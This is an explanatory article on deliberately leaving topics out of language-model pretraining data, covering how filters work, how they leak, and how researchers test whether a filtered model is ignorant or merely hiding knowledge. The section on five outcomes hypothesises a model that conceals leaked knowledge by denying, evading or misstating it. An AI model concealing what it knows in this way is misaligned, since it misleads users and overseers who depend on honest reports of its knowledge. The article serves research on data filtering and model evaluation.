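# Deliberate gaps in pretraining data and what language models know, believe and conceal

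## Gaps in training data and what may follow from them

A deliberate gap in pretraining data is a topic, period or kind of content that someone chose to leave out of the text a language model first learns from. Some developers leave out material on weapons, and some researchers leave out everything written after a certain year. When asked about the missing subject, called the target topic, the model may have no relevant information, work out an answer from related text, make one up, or have the information after all, and its responses can look identical in all of these cases.

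### Pretraining and post-training

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation that depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the model processes a huge collection of text, called the corpus, and at every position assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce a penalty of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a sentence ends in the year 1874 and the model gave 1874 a probability of 0.02, the penalty is about 5.6 bits; at a probability of 0.5, it is 1 bit. Researchers measure how improbable a passage is under a finished model by adding up these penalties and dividing by the passage's length in bytes. They call the result the model's surprise.

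A language model learns a date or a rule of grammar during pretraining only because knowing it makes some part of the corpus easier to predict. If a subject never occurs in the corpus, pretraining does not adjust the weights to encode it in this way.

Post-training comes afterwards and uses far less text. It aims to shape the model's behaviour, so that it answers questions, follows instructions and refuses certain requests. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights through every stage. Pretraining covered 500 billion tokens of web text. Midtraining, in which the model still only predicts the next token, added 50 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text. Post-training then used 2.15 million example conversations, about 4 billion tokens over two passes, and 270,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer. Rathi and Radford (2026),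 in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, describe pretraining as supplying capabilities more or less indiscriminately and post-training as bringing them out in a form people can use.

Most post-training is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of text. Anyone with a copy of the weights can fine-tune the model again.

This is why a gap differs from a refusal. Post-training that teaches a model to refuse changes how it responds to a subject but leaves the knowledge in its weights, so a cleverly worded prompt or a little more fine-tuning may bring the knowledge back. Much the same is true of unlearning, which is training after pretraining to suppress knowledge the model already has. For this reason, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the corpus instead in *Deep Ignorance*. EleutherAI's companion post, also titled *Deep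 Ignorance*, explains that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is of little use to a bomb-maker even if it never refuses. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), likewise judges that undoing a filter often takes much more fine-tuning than undoing a post-training safeguard, though it did not find filters in protein models reliably durable.

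A gap in training data affects only what is in the model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use target material that a user pastes into the prompt, a weakness that refusals do not share.

### Who makes gaps, and why

The best-known reason for leaving text out of training data is safety. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic experimented with removing text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because it could help people with only basic technical backgrounds build them. A second reason is to prevent a model from having already seen the events it is asked to forecast. The makers of history models therefore use only text written before a chosen date. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) stopped at 1913 in *A Language Model from 1913*, and Levine, Duvenaud and Radford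 (2026) stopped at the end of 1930 in *Introducing talkie*. A third reason is ideological. In *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration direct providers of public AI services to filter all training data for "illegal and unhealthy information", including content that violates the "socialist core values". Finally, Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI from one model's corpus to test whether training on text about misbehaving AI systems makes a model more likely to misbehave.

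Outsiders often know little about such choices. EleutherAI said in 2025 that the developers who reported filtering for safety did not describe their methods, say how much data they had removed or measure how filtering affected their models' capabilities.

A gap in pretraining data lasts only if post-training preserves it. Ordinary post-training data would teach a history model modern facts and manners, so Levine and colleagues drew their first question-and-answer pairs from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They still used a modern model to judge the answers later, and they concede that this influenced their model. Luo and colleagues were stricter and rejected any training answer containing words that did not appear in its pre-1913 source passage, apart from a short list of function words.

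### Five outcomes

An invented fact makes the possibilities easier to separate. Suppose the Treaty of Lindmark ended a war between two river states in 1874. A developer removes every document that a filter flags as being about the treaty, but keeps histories of the war and records of river trade. The developer then trains a model from scratch on the remaining documents, which we call the filtered model. The unfiltered baseline has the same design but is trained on the full corpus. When asked what year the treaty ended the war, the baseline correctly answers 1874, while the filtered model answers 1873.

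One explanation is ignorance, meaning that the weights hold no information that would let the model answer better than chance. Such a model may respond that it does not know. But if it must choose among 1869, 1873, 1874 and 1878, it will pick 1873 about one time in four.

The answer could also be a reconstruction, in which the model infers removed content from related content that the developer kept. A surviving history dates the last battle to October 1873, and a surviving tariff table shows the river tolls ending in January 1875. The model infers that the treaty probably falls between the two, picks the year of the last battle, and is off by one year. With a slightly better clue, it would have been right without having trained on any document about the treaty.

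The model may instead reply that four delegates signed the treaty in Lindmark town hall on 9 May 1873. This is confabulation, a fluent, specific answer with no knowledge behind it and no sign of doubt. The kept corpus describes many other treaties with their dates, places and delegates, so pretraining has made an answer of that form likely whether or not the model has learned the details. A model that confabulates the date is also ignorant of it, since confabulation is a property of the answer and ignorance is a condition of the weights.

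The remaining possibilities require a source for the fact, and filters sometimes leave one in the corpus by mistake. Target material that remains despite the filter is called leakage. For example, a filter might miss an old almanac with the entry "Lindmark, Tr. of, 1874". The model may have learned the date from it but still answer a plain question with 1873, the year that appears next to the war's name in hundreds of other documents. If the model is given the almanac page up to the date, however, it supplies 1874. Information that is stored in the weights but that ordinary questions do not bring out is called latent knowledge.

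Concealment means that the model has the information but denies, avoids or misstates it. Perhaps the almanac leaked and post-training then rewarded answers that steered away from the treaty. The model might insist that no such treaty exists, change the subject, or give the date as 1873. An open refusal also counts, though it is the easiest form to notice. The definition concerns behaviour and does not require anything like an intention to deceive.

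The same wrong year is therefore compatible with all five. The right year, 1874, would also be less conclusive than it seems, because a model could reach it through a lucky guess, a good inference or an almanac that leaked into the training data.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) try to make parts of this vocabulary exact in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They separate storage from recall with two tests, the second stricter than the first. A model *encodes* a fact if it gets the fact right in more than half of its gradable answers to at least one prompt that reproduces the original context, like the almanac page. It *knows* the fact only if it passes the same threshold on each of four questions. For the treaty, two would ask for its year and two would ask which treaty belongs to that year, with enough detail in each question to allow only one answer. A model that encodes a fact without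 knowing it has latent knowledge in the sense used here. The paper also describes "inference without encoding", which is close to reconstruction. In this case the model fails the storage test but answers correctly once it can write out intermediate steps. Calderon and colleagues warn that this last group may include guesses, and facts that their storage test missed.

### The tools for telling them apart

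A model can score above chance on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject, because the options are printed with the question. Guessing among four options gets 25 percent on average, so a single answer is very weak evidence of what the model knows. On one biology test that O'Brien and colleagues used, which has 868 questions, pure guessing scores between about 22 and 28 percent nineteen times in twenty. A score well above that range needs an explanation, but the explanation may be cues in the options rather than knowledge. On the full biology benchmark from which the 868 questions came, always picking the longest option scores 46 percent. O'Brien and colleagues made the smaller test by removing questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

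Fill-in (cloze) questions remove part of this help. The prompt is "The Treaty of Lindmark was signed in", with no list of options. The researcher measures the probability the model assigns to each candidate ending separately, corrects for length, and takes the most likely ending as the answer. The model cannot compare the options with one another, so cloze scores are usually lower and a little more trustworthy as a measure of what is in the weights.

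Both formats test only a model's outputs, whereas a linear probe uses its activations, the long list of numbers that each layer produces as the model reads a text. The probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum, *w*·*h* + *b*, where *h* is the list of activations and *w* and *b* are values fitted to labelled examples. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) gave models questions with candidate answers and trained a probe to predict from the activations whether each answer was correct. The facts used to fit the probe have to be different from the facts being tested, or its output may reflect what it learned from its own training examples rather than what the model knows.

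The same work formally defines hidden knowledge, which is close to latent knowledge but narrower. For each question, every correct answer is paired with every plausible incorrect one, and *K* is the share of pairs in which a given scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. For example, suppose the correct answer is 1874 and the incorrect answers are 1869, 1873 and 1878. If the model's output probabilities rank 1874 above 1869 and 1878 but below 1873, *K* is 2/3. If the probe ranks 1874 above all three, its *K* is 1. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts when the average *K* from an internal method exceeds the average from every method based on output probabilities, by a margin large enough to rule out noise. By this definition, the almanac prompt would reveal latent knowledge but not hidden knowledge, because it works through ordinary outputs.

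Researchers can also use fine-tuning as a test. In a relearning test, they train the model further and record how quickly, and from what data, the missing performance returns. Training on the sentence that contains the treaty's date would teach the model the date, so for isolated facts it is more informative to train on some of the removed facts and test the model on others. A second version uses text unrelated to the target topic. Such text cannot supply a missing fact, so if performance on the topic jumps anyway, something had been suppressing it. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on both biology papers close to the removed material and Wikipedia articles.

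The table gives the pattern to expect from each outcome in a clean case, with scores taken over many questions on the target topic.

| Outcome | Score on questions | Relearning | Linear probe | Rewordings | Unrelated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Chance | Slow | Chance | "Don't know", or scattered guesses | No recovery |
| Reconstruction | Above chance where clues remain | Often fast | May pick up the clues | Steady where the clues are strong | Little change |
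| Confabulation | Chance | Slow | Chance | Confident, but details often shift | No recovery |
| Latent knowledge | Low, sometimes near chance | Fast | Above chance | Some wordings bring out the answer | Recovery if earlier training suppressed it |
| Concealment | Low, possibly below chance | Fast | Above chance | Steady denial or evasion | Often recovery |

A model that guesses among four options will pick the right one a quarter of the time. A model that hardly ever picks it, as in the below-chance entry, must be using some information about which option is right. Ignorance and confabulation have almost the same entries, and only the wording of the answers distinguishes them.

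Fast relearning is the least reliable sign of latent knowledge when taken alone. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, withheld the training signal for replies to check from chess models and later restored it. The models then learned the skill with a small fraction of the data that a fresh model needed, although they had never been trained on it. As a control, they scrambled the move labels by a fixed rule, which made a task just as hard for a fresh model. The chess models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn this task as to learn the real skill. The head start was therefore specific to check, but it came from training on the rest of the games, not from hidden training on the withheld skill. Such general progress probably helps a model learn an arbitrary date much less than a skill, because little else in the corpus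 depends on the date. For anything with more structure than a date, quick recovery is about as consistent with reconstruction as with latent knowledge.

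## How a topic is removed from a corpus and what slips through

The developer in the treaty example used a filter that missed one almanac. A real corpus contains hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so researchers rely on software fast enough to run on every page. That software misses some of the target material and removes some unrelated text.

### A keyword list and a classifier

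O'Brien and colleagues describe their filter in unusual detail. They wanted to remove knowledge related to biological weapons. As a harmless stand-in, they used the virology and laboratory techniques covered by WMDP-Bio, the public benchmark from which their 868 questions came. The benchmark's makers had gathered 24,453 scientific papers on these subjects and, for contrast, 66,360 on the rest of biology.

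The first stage is a keyword list. O'Brien and colleagues took 15,231 target papers set aside for building the filter and had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extract scientific terms unlikely to appear in ordinary text. They then asked the same model whether each term, on its own, was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if target papers accounted for at least 40 percent of its occurrences. The remaining 6,178 terms include expected ones, such as "filoviruses", the family that includes Ebola, but also everyday biology terms, such as "bioinformatics" and "hematopoiesis" (the formation of blood cells).

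A program then searched all 410 million documents in the pretraining corpus for these terms. The 91.58 percent of documents that contained fewer than two of them went straight into the training data. In the full pipeline, the remaining 8.42 percent, about 35 million documents, went on to a second stage.

The second stage is a classifier based on ModernBERT-Large, a small language model designed to analyse text rather than write it. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned it on 198,184 labelled documents to score each text between 0 and 1. Because the target papers were all scientific and most of the web is not, they also had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and they added web pages that Llama had labelled. The classifier reads a long document in chunks and rejects the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. They set the threshold at 0.0105, so even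 a low score can lead to rejection. With a threshold of 0.5, the two stages together removed only 0.94 percent of pretraining documents.

O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter skips the classifier and discards every document that contains two or more listed terms. It removed 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of the midtraining documents. When they applied both the term list and the classifier to the midtraining data, they removed 4.96 percent of it.

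Filtering added 0.83 percent to the compute needed to train one model. Building the two-stage pipeline and running it on all the data took about 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, while training took 3.14 × 10²². About half of the filtering operations went into generating synthetic text. The filtering total leaves out the keyword search, which runs on ordinary processors and uses very little compute.

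### Precision, recall and the documents that survive

Two numbers describe a filter's mistakes. Recall is the share of all target documents that the filter removes. Precision is the share of the removed documents that really were about the target topic. If *TP* is the number of target documents removed, *FN* the number missed and *FP* the number of harmless documents removed, then

recall = *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*) and precision = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*).

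Suppose a corpus has 400 million documents and 1 percent of them, 4 million, are about the target topic. A filter with 98 percent recall removes 3.92 million of these and leaves 80,000. If its precision is 44 percent, it removes 3.92 / 0.44 = 8.9 million documents in total, of which about 5 million are harmless. Documents in O'Brien and colleagues' corpus average about 1,200 tokens, so the 80,000 remaining documents would contain nearly 100 million tokens about the target topic. Raising recall to 99.9 percent would still leave 4,000 documents.

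*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) states that O'Brien and colleagues' "hazardous biology classifier" achieves only 44 percent precision at 98 percent recall. But the original figures, 44.02 and 98.21 percent, are for the keyword list alone, not the ModernBERT classifier.

These figures also come from a test set that is very unlike the web. More than a third of its documents were about the target topic, and precision depends heavily on that proportion. On a version of the test without any web pages, the keyword list's precision was 58 percent. The recall figure is probably too high, because the only target web pages in the test were ones the list had already flagged. The other target documents were scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. The test therefore could not include a web page that discusses the topic in words absent from the list. O'Brien and colleagues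 acknowledge that they never measured the filter's accuracy on the real corpus, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. They infer from the filtered models' low scores that recall was high enough.

A small sample of the documents removed by the two-stage filter included an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short, a market report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, and a programmer's question about protecting software from being copied. Mistakes like these barely affected the models' general benchmark scores. Still, the filter unintentionally left the models with less training text about how the pandemic affected sport and trade.

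A classifier that scores better on a test set can still be a worse filter. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had no labelled documents about weapons, so they generated some with a language model and used them to compare several classifiers by F1 score. This score combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) and is high only when both are high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of forbidden content, came first with 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on examples, scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they tried it as a second step after the small model. The model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on weapons knowledge, and the small classifier worked better alone. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

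### Filtering words instead of documents

A page about cheese may contain one paragraph on food poisoning, and a filter that works on whole documents has to keep or discard both. Models can also learn from fragments. For example, Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, picked up some basic French from stray phrases in English documents. They therefore filter individual tokens, trying to remove medicine while leaving neighbouring subjects such as biology intact.

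Rathi and Radford compare two ways of filtering target tokens. Loss masking leaves the text intact but drops the training penalty on those tokens, so the model isn't trained to predict them but still reads them as context for later words. Suppose the first four words of "The treaty of 1874 abolished the river tolls" are marked as target text. Under loss masking, the model is still trained to predict "abolished the river tolls" with "1874" in view, and it may come to connect the two. Removal also replaces each target token with a placeholder, so the model reads four blanks followed by "abolished the river tolls". This prevents the model from making the connection but leaves it with broken sentences. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing removal took about four times as much medical text as undoing loss masking, so models probably do learn from target tokens left in as context.

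Both methods need a label for every token, and token labels are much harder to get than document labels. Rathi and Radford got theirs from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to represent a language model's activations as a combination of features from a long list, with only a few features active on any one token. Many of the features respond to a recognisable theme. Rathi and Radford used an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features, built for Google's Gemma 2 9B. One language model described what each feature responds to, and another sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. After Rathi and Radford discarded the features with unreliable descriptions, 600 medical ones remained.

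A token counts as medical if at least two of these features respond to it at four standard deviations or more above their average. Requiring two helps because some features are so broad that they also respond to biochemistry. The procedure then checks the neighbours of each medical token, adds any that at least one medical feature responds to at all, and repeats this until there are no more to add. This is meant to label all of "insert the catheter" as medical text, instead of only the last word.

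Running a model with 9 billion weights over an entire corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used the autoencoder only to label a sample. They then used 8.2 million tokens to fit a linear probe to the activations of two much smaller models, one reading forwards and the other backwards. Both directions matter because "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program, and the word that shows which is meant may come later. On web text, the probe reached an F1 score of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a probe on ModernBERT-Large, the model behind O'Brien and colleagues' classifier.

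Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering by training models with 521 million parameters on corpora from which they had filtered 3 to 50 percent of tokens. When both methods reduced medical ability by the same amount, token filtering did less harm to the models' ability in biology.

### What happens when the labels are wrong

Rathi and Radford also deliberately added errors to their labels. Their token classifier agrees with the autoencoder's labels 89 percent of the time, so flipping each of its labels with probability *r* gives an error rate of 1 − 0.89(1 − *r*) − 0.11*r*. Flipping one label in ten raises the error rate from 11 to about 19 percent. They found that the first small increases in error made filtering much less effective, and that further increases had less and less effect.

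Their remedy is to filter more aggressively. Even a poor classifier tends to give medical text higher scores than other text, so a low enough threshold removes nearly all of the medical text and much, but not all, of the rest. A large enough model can then learn the other subjects from what remains. However, models trained this way were worse at everything, so the remedy suits developers who can train a bigger model.

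Random flips are probably a gentler test than real errors. A real classifier may consistently miss a subfield, a language or a style of writing, so that the surviving text covers one part of the topic thoroughly instead of all of it thinly. *DETER* (2026) leaves open what effect missed subfields have. It filtered medical text and also trained the model against predicting some of it. The model can still learn normally from a medical document the classifier misses, while a harmless document flagged by mistake is lost and may also be trained against. The same classifier sorted some of the test documents into medical and non-medical, so those tests could share its errors, although *DETER* also used outside benchmarks.

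Researchers disagree about whether the documents that a filter misses matter more as models grow. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning in which the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models got larger. On that view, larger models need more accurate filters. Rathi and Radford, however, found that the difference between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, up to 1.8 billion weights, even with an imperfect classifier. They concede that much larger models might still learn dangerous skills from the few examples that slip through. Neither group trained a model anywhere near the size of the current leading ones.

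Even with perfect labels, a filter could miss text that makes a model better at a topic, because the labels only mark text that is *about* the topic. A passage on general chemistry might help a model answer a medical question without containing any medicine. This may be part of the reason that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better against broad fields of knowledge than against narrow behaviours. A field has its own vocabulary, whereas a behaviour such as deception can appear in almost any kind of text.

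### Confining a topic to weights that can be deleted

Shilov and colleagues assume that any filter will miss some target text, and they try to limit what the model learns from it. Their method, selective gradient masking, leaves the target text in the corpus and controls which weights that text can change. It is a variant of an earlier method, gradient routing.

Each training step computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the penalty. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for the target topic. In the main experiments, the reserved part was one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 units that process each position separately.

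The training procedure treats each document according to its label. If a document is labelled as target text, the procedure sets the gradient to zero for all weights outside the reserved part, so only the reserved weights change. If a document is confidently labelled as being about something else, the procedure switches the reserved weights off, so the model learns to work without them. Documents with uncertain labels go through ordinary training and can change any weight. When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which deletes most of what the model learned about the topic.

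The first experiment used simple children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target topic and a model of 64 million weights. Shilov and colleagues knew the language of every story, so they could hide a chosen share of the Spanish ones in the uncertain group. When they hid 20 percent, the model read 144 million Spanish tokens without any masking. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish only about as well as an ordinary model trained on the English stories plus 965,000 Spanish tokens. The unmasked Spanish text therefore had about 0.7 percent of its normal effect, whereas text missed by a filter would have had its full effect. This percentage stayed at or below 2 with up to 40 percent of the Spanish hidden, and it fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

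The method still works when some labels are missing because training on the labelled stories makes the reserved weights the part of the network that handles Spanish. The network then uses those weights for unlabelled Spanish stories too, so much of the gradient from these stories falls on them. Shilov and colleagues checked this by measuring gradients with the masking turned off. Spanish stories produced far larger gradients on the reserved weights than English stories did. On the remaining weights, English stories produced only slightly larger gradients than Spanish ones, so gradient size does not fully explain the result. The researchers suspect that gradient direction also matters.

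Spanish is easy to remove because it shares so few words with English. For a harder test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. The labels came from Wikipedia's own classifier and gave each article only one topic, so some biology was bound to remain in articles labelled as medicine or chemistry. They compared masking with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. At any level of general knowledge, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. It had also learned more from the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model, which was not trained on those articles.

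Masking slowed training on general knowledge by about 5 or 6 percent. It gave no more protection against retraining than strict filtering did, since both models needed about 92 million biology tokens to catch up with the unfiltered baseline. Its advantage is that it works better when labels are wrong, but the evidence for this comes from very small models. Biology made up nearly 4 percent of the Wikipedia text, probably much more than a dangerous topic would in a web corpus. Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, not whether they could answer questions or carry out tasks.

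The method leaves the developer with two versions of the model, from before and after the deletion. Shilov and colleagues suggest giving trusted researchers access to the earlier version. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) later extends the approach to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. When a detector flags unwanted behaviour, the procedure blocks the update to the weights that will be kept and doubles the update to a set that can be removed.

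### Why date filters leak

Filtering by date can fail, although it looks easier than filtering by topic because libraries record when books came out. History models have turned out to contain information from after their cutoffs.

Levine and colleagues built a classifier that looks for anachronistic runs of words and used it to remove suspicious documents from talkie's corpus, which was supposed to end in 1930. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie still named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed several of his New Deal laws, some with the wrong year. The main text of the announcement attributes this answer to an earlier version with 7 billion weights, but a caption attributes it to the version with 13 billion. Both versions had probably learned about the New Deal. In an early run of Luo and colleagues' own test, the chat version of talkie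 dated it to 1933, and the version they list is the larger one. According to Levine and colleagues, the larger model also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Later material can get into a corpus of old texts in several ways. A modern document may carry the wrong date, and an old book may come with a later introduction or footnotes. Transcribing scanned books can also introduce errors. Conventional text-recognition software garbles the pages so badly that a model trained on its output reaches only 30 percent of the performance it would reach with human transcriptions and the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raises this to 70 percent. Newer AI systems read the pages more accurately but sometimes insert modern facts, so their cleaner text may be less safe for training a history model.

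Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details from the corpus for TypewriterLM, their model with a 1913 cutoff. An earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, had learned to write "Digitized by Google" from such material. But they found that text from after the cutoff could still get in. Nearly 98 percent of the corpus came from Harvard Library's digitised books, which they selected by the main date in each catalogue record. For a journal or an annual series, that date can be the year of the first volume, so a series that began before 1913 could bring in volumes from decades later.

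Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to this error. TypewriterLM gave 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic, probably from a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that started in 1882. That match is uncertain because the volume dates the republic to October 18 and the model's answer was November 27. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which started in 1789. The researchers have not found the source of a third leak, about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919.

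A catalogue error like this can do more damage than an occasional classifier mistake, because it lets whole volumes into the corpus at once. It is also easier to fix once someone notices it.

### What developers disclose about their filters

Rathi and Radford report that most leading developers use basic filtering for safety. Public descriptions of this filtering can be very short. On its Transparency Hub, a website with summaries of its models, Anthropic lists "deduplication and classification" among the cleaning and filtering methods for Claude Opus 4.7. It does not specify there what the classifiers looked for, how much text they removed, or whether it used a filter like the one Chen and colleagues tested. If the model did badly on a weapons question, an outsider could not tell from this description whether the cause was missing data or later training.

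The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filters that removed duplicates (to reduce memorisation), personal data and content that was not safe for work. Beam's developers list "pretraining data filtering for harmful content" as part of their safety work, but this does not necessarily mean that they removed dangerous subjects, since they leave tailored detection of individual harms to future training runs.

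## Ignorance in models trained on filtered data

Researchers can't confirm that a fact is missing by inspecting a model's weights, so they look for a pattern of test scores that is hard to explain otherwise. A filtered model should do no better than chance on the target topic, while the unfiltered baseline does clearly better. The two should score about the same on other subjects, since a model that is worse at everything would fail the target questions too. The test must also be designed so that a model without the knowledge scores at chance, which is hard to do.

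### Why the raw biology test misleads

WMDP-Bio, the benchmark behind O'Brien and colleagues' filter, has 1,273 four-option questions on subjects such as virology, gene-delivery viruses and bioterrorism. Always choosing the longest option gives the correct answer to 46 percent of them. One question asks what the enzyme RNA-dependent RNA polymerase does when influenza viruses multiply, and the correct option is the longest and most detailed of the four.

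O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered baseline scored 52.8 percent on the full benchmark, less than seven points above the score from always choosing the longest option. Two of their filtered models scored 39.9 and 41.2 percent, and cues in the options could account for both scores.

The robust test of 868 questions leaves out the 405 that three much larger models all answered correctly when shown only the answer options. Each model picked the correct option 50 to 55 percent of the time this way.

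Some cues remain even in the robust test. Without seeing the questions, the best guesser, Llama 3.3 70B, was right on about 696 of the 1,273. Excluding the 405 leaves about 291 correct answers out of 868, or 34 percent. Part of this may be real knowledge, because a model that has learned virology can recognise a true statement about it. Still, a score in the mid-thirties on the robust test is weak evidence that a model knows the subject.

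For the fill-in test, O'Brien and colleagues dropped 197 questions that make no sense without their options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer, and kept 1,076.

### Scores of the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. Filtering left less text, so they trained the filtered models on some of it twice to reach the same total. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the baseline and four ways of combining the keyword list with the classifier. MMLU is a general exam in 57 subjects, including law, history and physics. The last column averages MMLU with three tests of everyday reasoning and reading.

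| Filter | Robust multiple choice | Fill-in | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.0 |
| List throughout | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| List in pretraining, list and classifier in midtraining | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| List and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
| List and classifier in pretraining, list in midtraining | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

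The fill-in scores are the most direct evidence of ignorance. All four filtered models score within the range expected from guessing, while the baseline scores 11 points above chance.

The multiple-choice results are harder to interpret, because the filtered models still score 9 to 12 points above chance. They may have used cues in the options, reasoned from the general biology that the filters kept, or learned from documents that the filters missed. The scores do not distinguish between these explanations. Filtering also lowered scores on the 405 discarded questions, from 73 percent to 49 and 57 percent in the two filtered models tested, so having read about the subject helped even when the options gave clues to the answer.

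A filtered model might also do badly because the filter removed biology quizzes, leaving the model unfamiliar with the format. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the baseline and one filtered model on 98,764 multiple-choice documents screened with the keyword list. Both models gained about two points on the robust test, and the gap between them stayed at nearly ten, so unfamiliarity with quizzes explains little of it.

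The general scores hardly changed, although they are noisy. One filtered model beat the baseline by seven points on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, much more than any of the drops in MMLU. A fall of one or two points in MMLU could easily be random variation in training.

A model can also score low while still having the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that scrambles a model's activations when it reads target text, to the unfiltered baseline. This lowered the multiple-choice score more than filtering did, but the effect wore off quickly under further training, even on unrelated text, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same.

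### A smaller drop at Anthropic

Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and the other on the same number of unfiltered documents. They then tested both on WMDP questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The unfiltered model, which they describe only as medium-sized, answered 33.7 ± 0.4 percent correctly, and the filtered model answered 30.8 ± 0.4 percent correctly. The difference is 2.9 percentage points, or about 9 percent of the unfiltered model's score.

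Chen and colleagues report it as a 33 percent reduction because they count only the part of the score above chance:

share kept = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

The filter removed the other third, or 33 percent, give or take about 6 points if the margins are standard errors. The same calculation for O'Brien and colleagues' models gives a reduction of 35 to 50 percent on the multiple-choice test and 84 to 100 percent on the fill-in test.

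Subtracting chance makes sense, but the result depends heavily on what counts as chance. Chen and colleagues describe no step for removing questions whose options give away the answer. If an ignorant model could score 28 percent from such cues alone, the baseline's real lead over chance was 5.7 points, and the filter removed about half of it. The filtered model scored above either estimate of chance, so it had probably learned less about weapons but still knew something about them.

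### Ignorance measured in computing power

The percentage that a model gets right on a quiz depends on how hard the questions are. Rathi and Radford also use compute slowdown, which expresses the effect of a filter as wasted training. If *C_f* is the compute spent on a filtered model, and *C_b* is the compute an unfiltered baseline would need to predict target text equally well, then

slowdown = *C_f* / *C_b*.

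Suppose a developer trains a filtered model with 10²¹ operations, and its loss on medical articles is 1.20 bits per byte. Two unfiltered models, trained with 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations, have losses of 1.30 and 1.10 respectively. On a graph of loss against training operations with logarithmic axes, a straight line between these two points reaches 1.20 at about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations. The slowdown is 10²¹ / (3 × 10¹⁷), or about 3,300, which means an unfiltered model could predict medical articles equally well with about 1/3,300 of the training computation.

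For Rathi and Radford's largest models, which have 1.8 billion weights, removing medical tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, meaning that an unfiltered model could predict medical text equally well with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30. Rathi and Radford increased training text in proportion to the number of weights, so compute grows with the square of a model's size. Dividing 1.8 billion by the square root of 7,000, which is about 84, shows that the token-filtered model predicts medical text roughly as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million weights. By the same calculation, the document-filtered model matches one with about 330 million. The smallest model in Rathi and Radford's stated range has 61 million weights, so the 7,000 figure may depend on extending the baseline's trend below the sizes they measured.

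The slowdown also grew with scale. Surprise tends to fall as a power of compute, so let it be *a*·*C*^(−α) for the baseline and *b*·*C*^(−β) for the filtered models. Setting the two equal and solving for *C_b* gives

slowdown = (*b*/*a*)^(1/α) · *C_f*^(1 − β/α).

Rathi and Radford found that β was smaller than α on medical text, which makes the last exponent positive. If β were half of α, for example, a hundred times more compute would make the slowdown ten times larger. However, as long as β is above zero, the filtered models still get better at predicting medical text as they grow. A larger slowdown means a model is further behind its baseline, but it may still know more than a smaller filtered model.

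In models of up to 521 million weights, waiting until 40 percent of the way through training to start filtering made it about ten times less effective.

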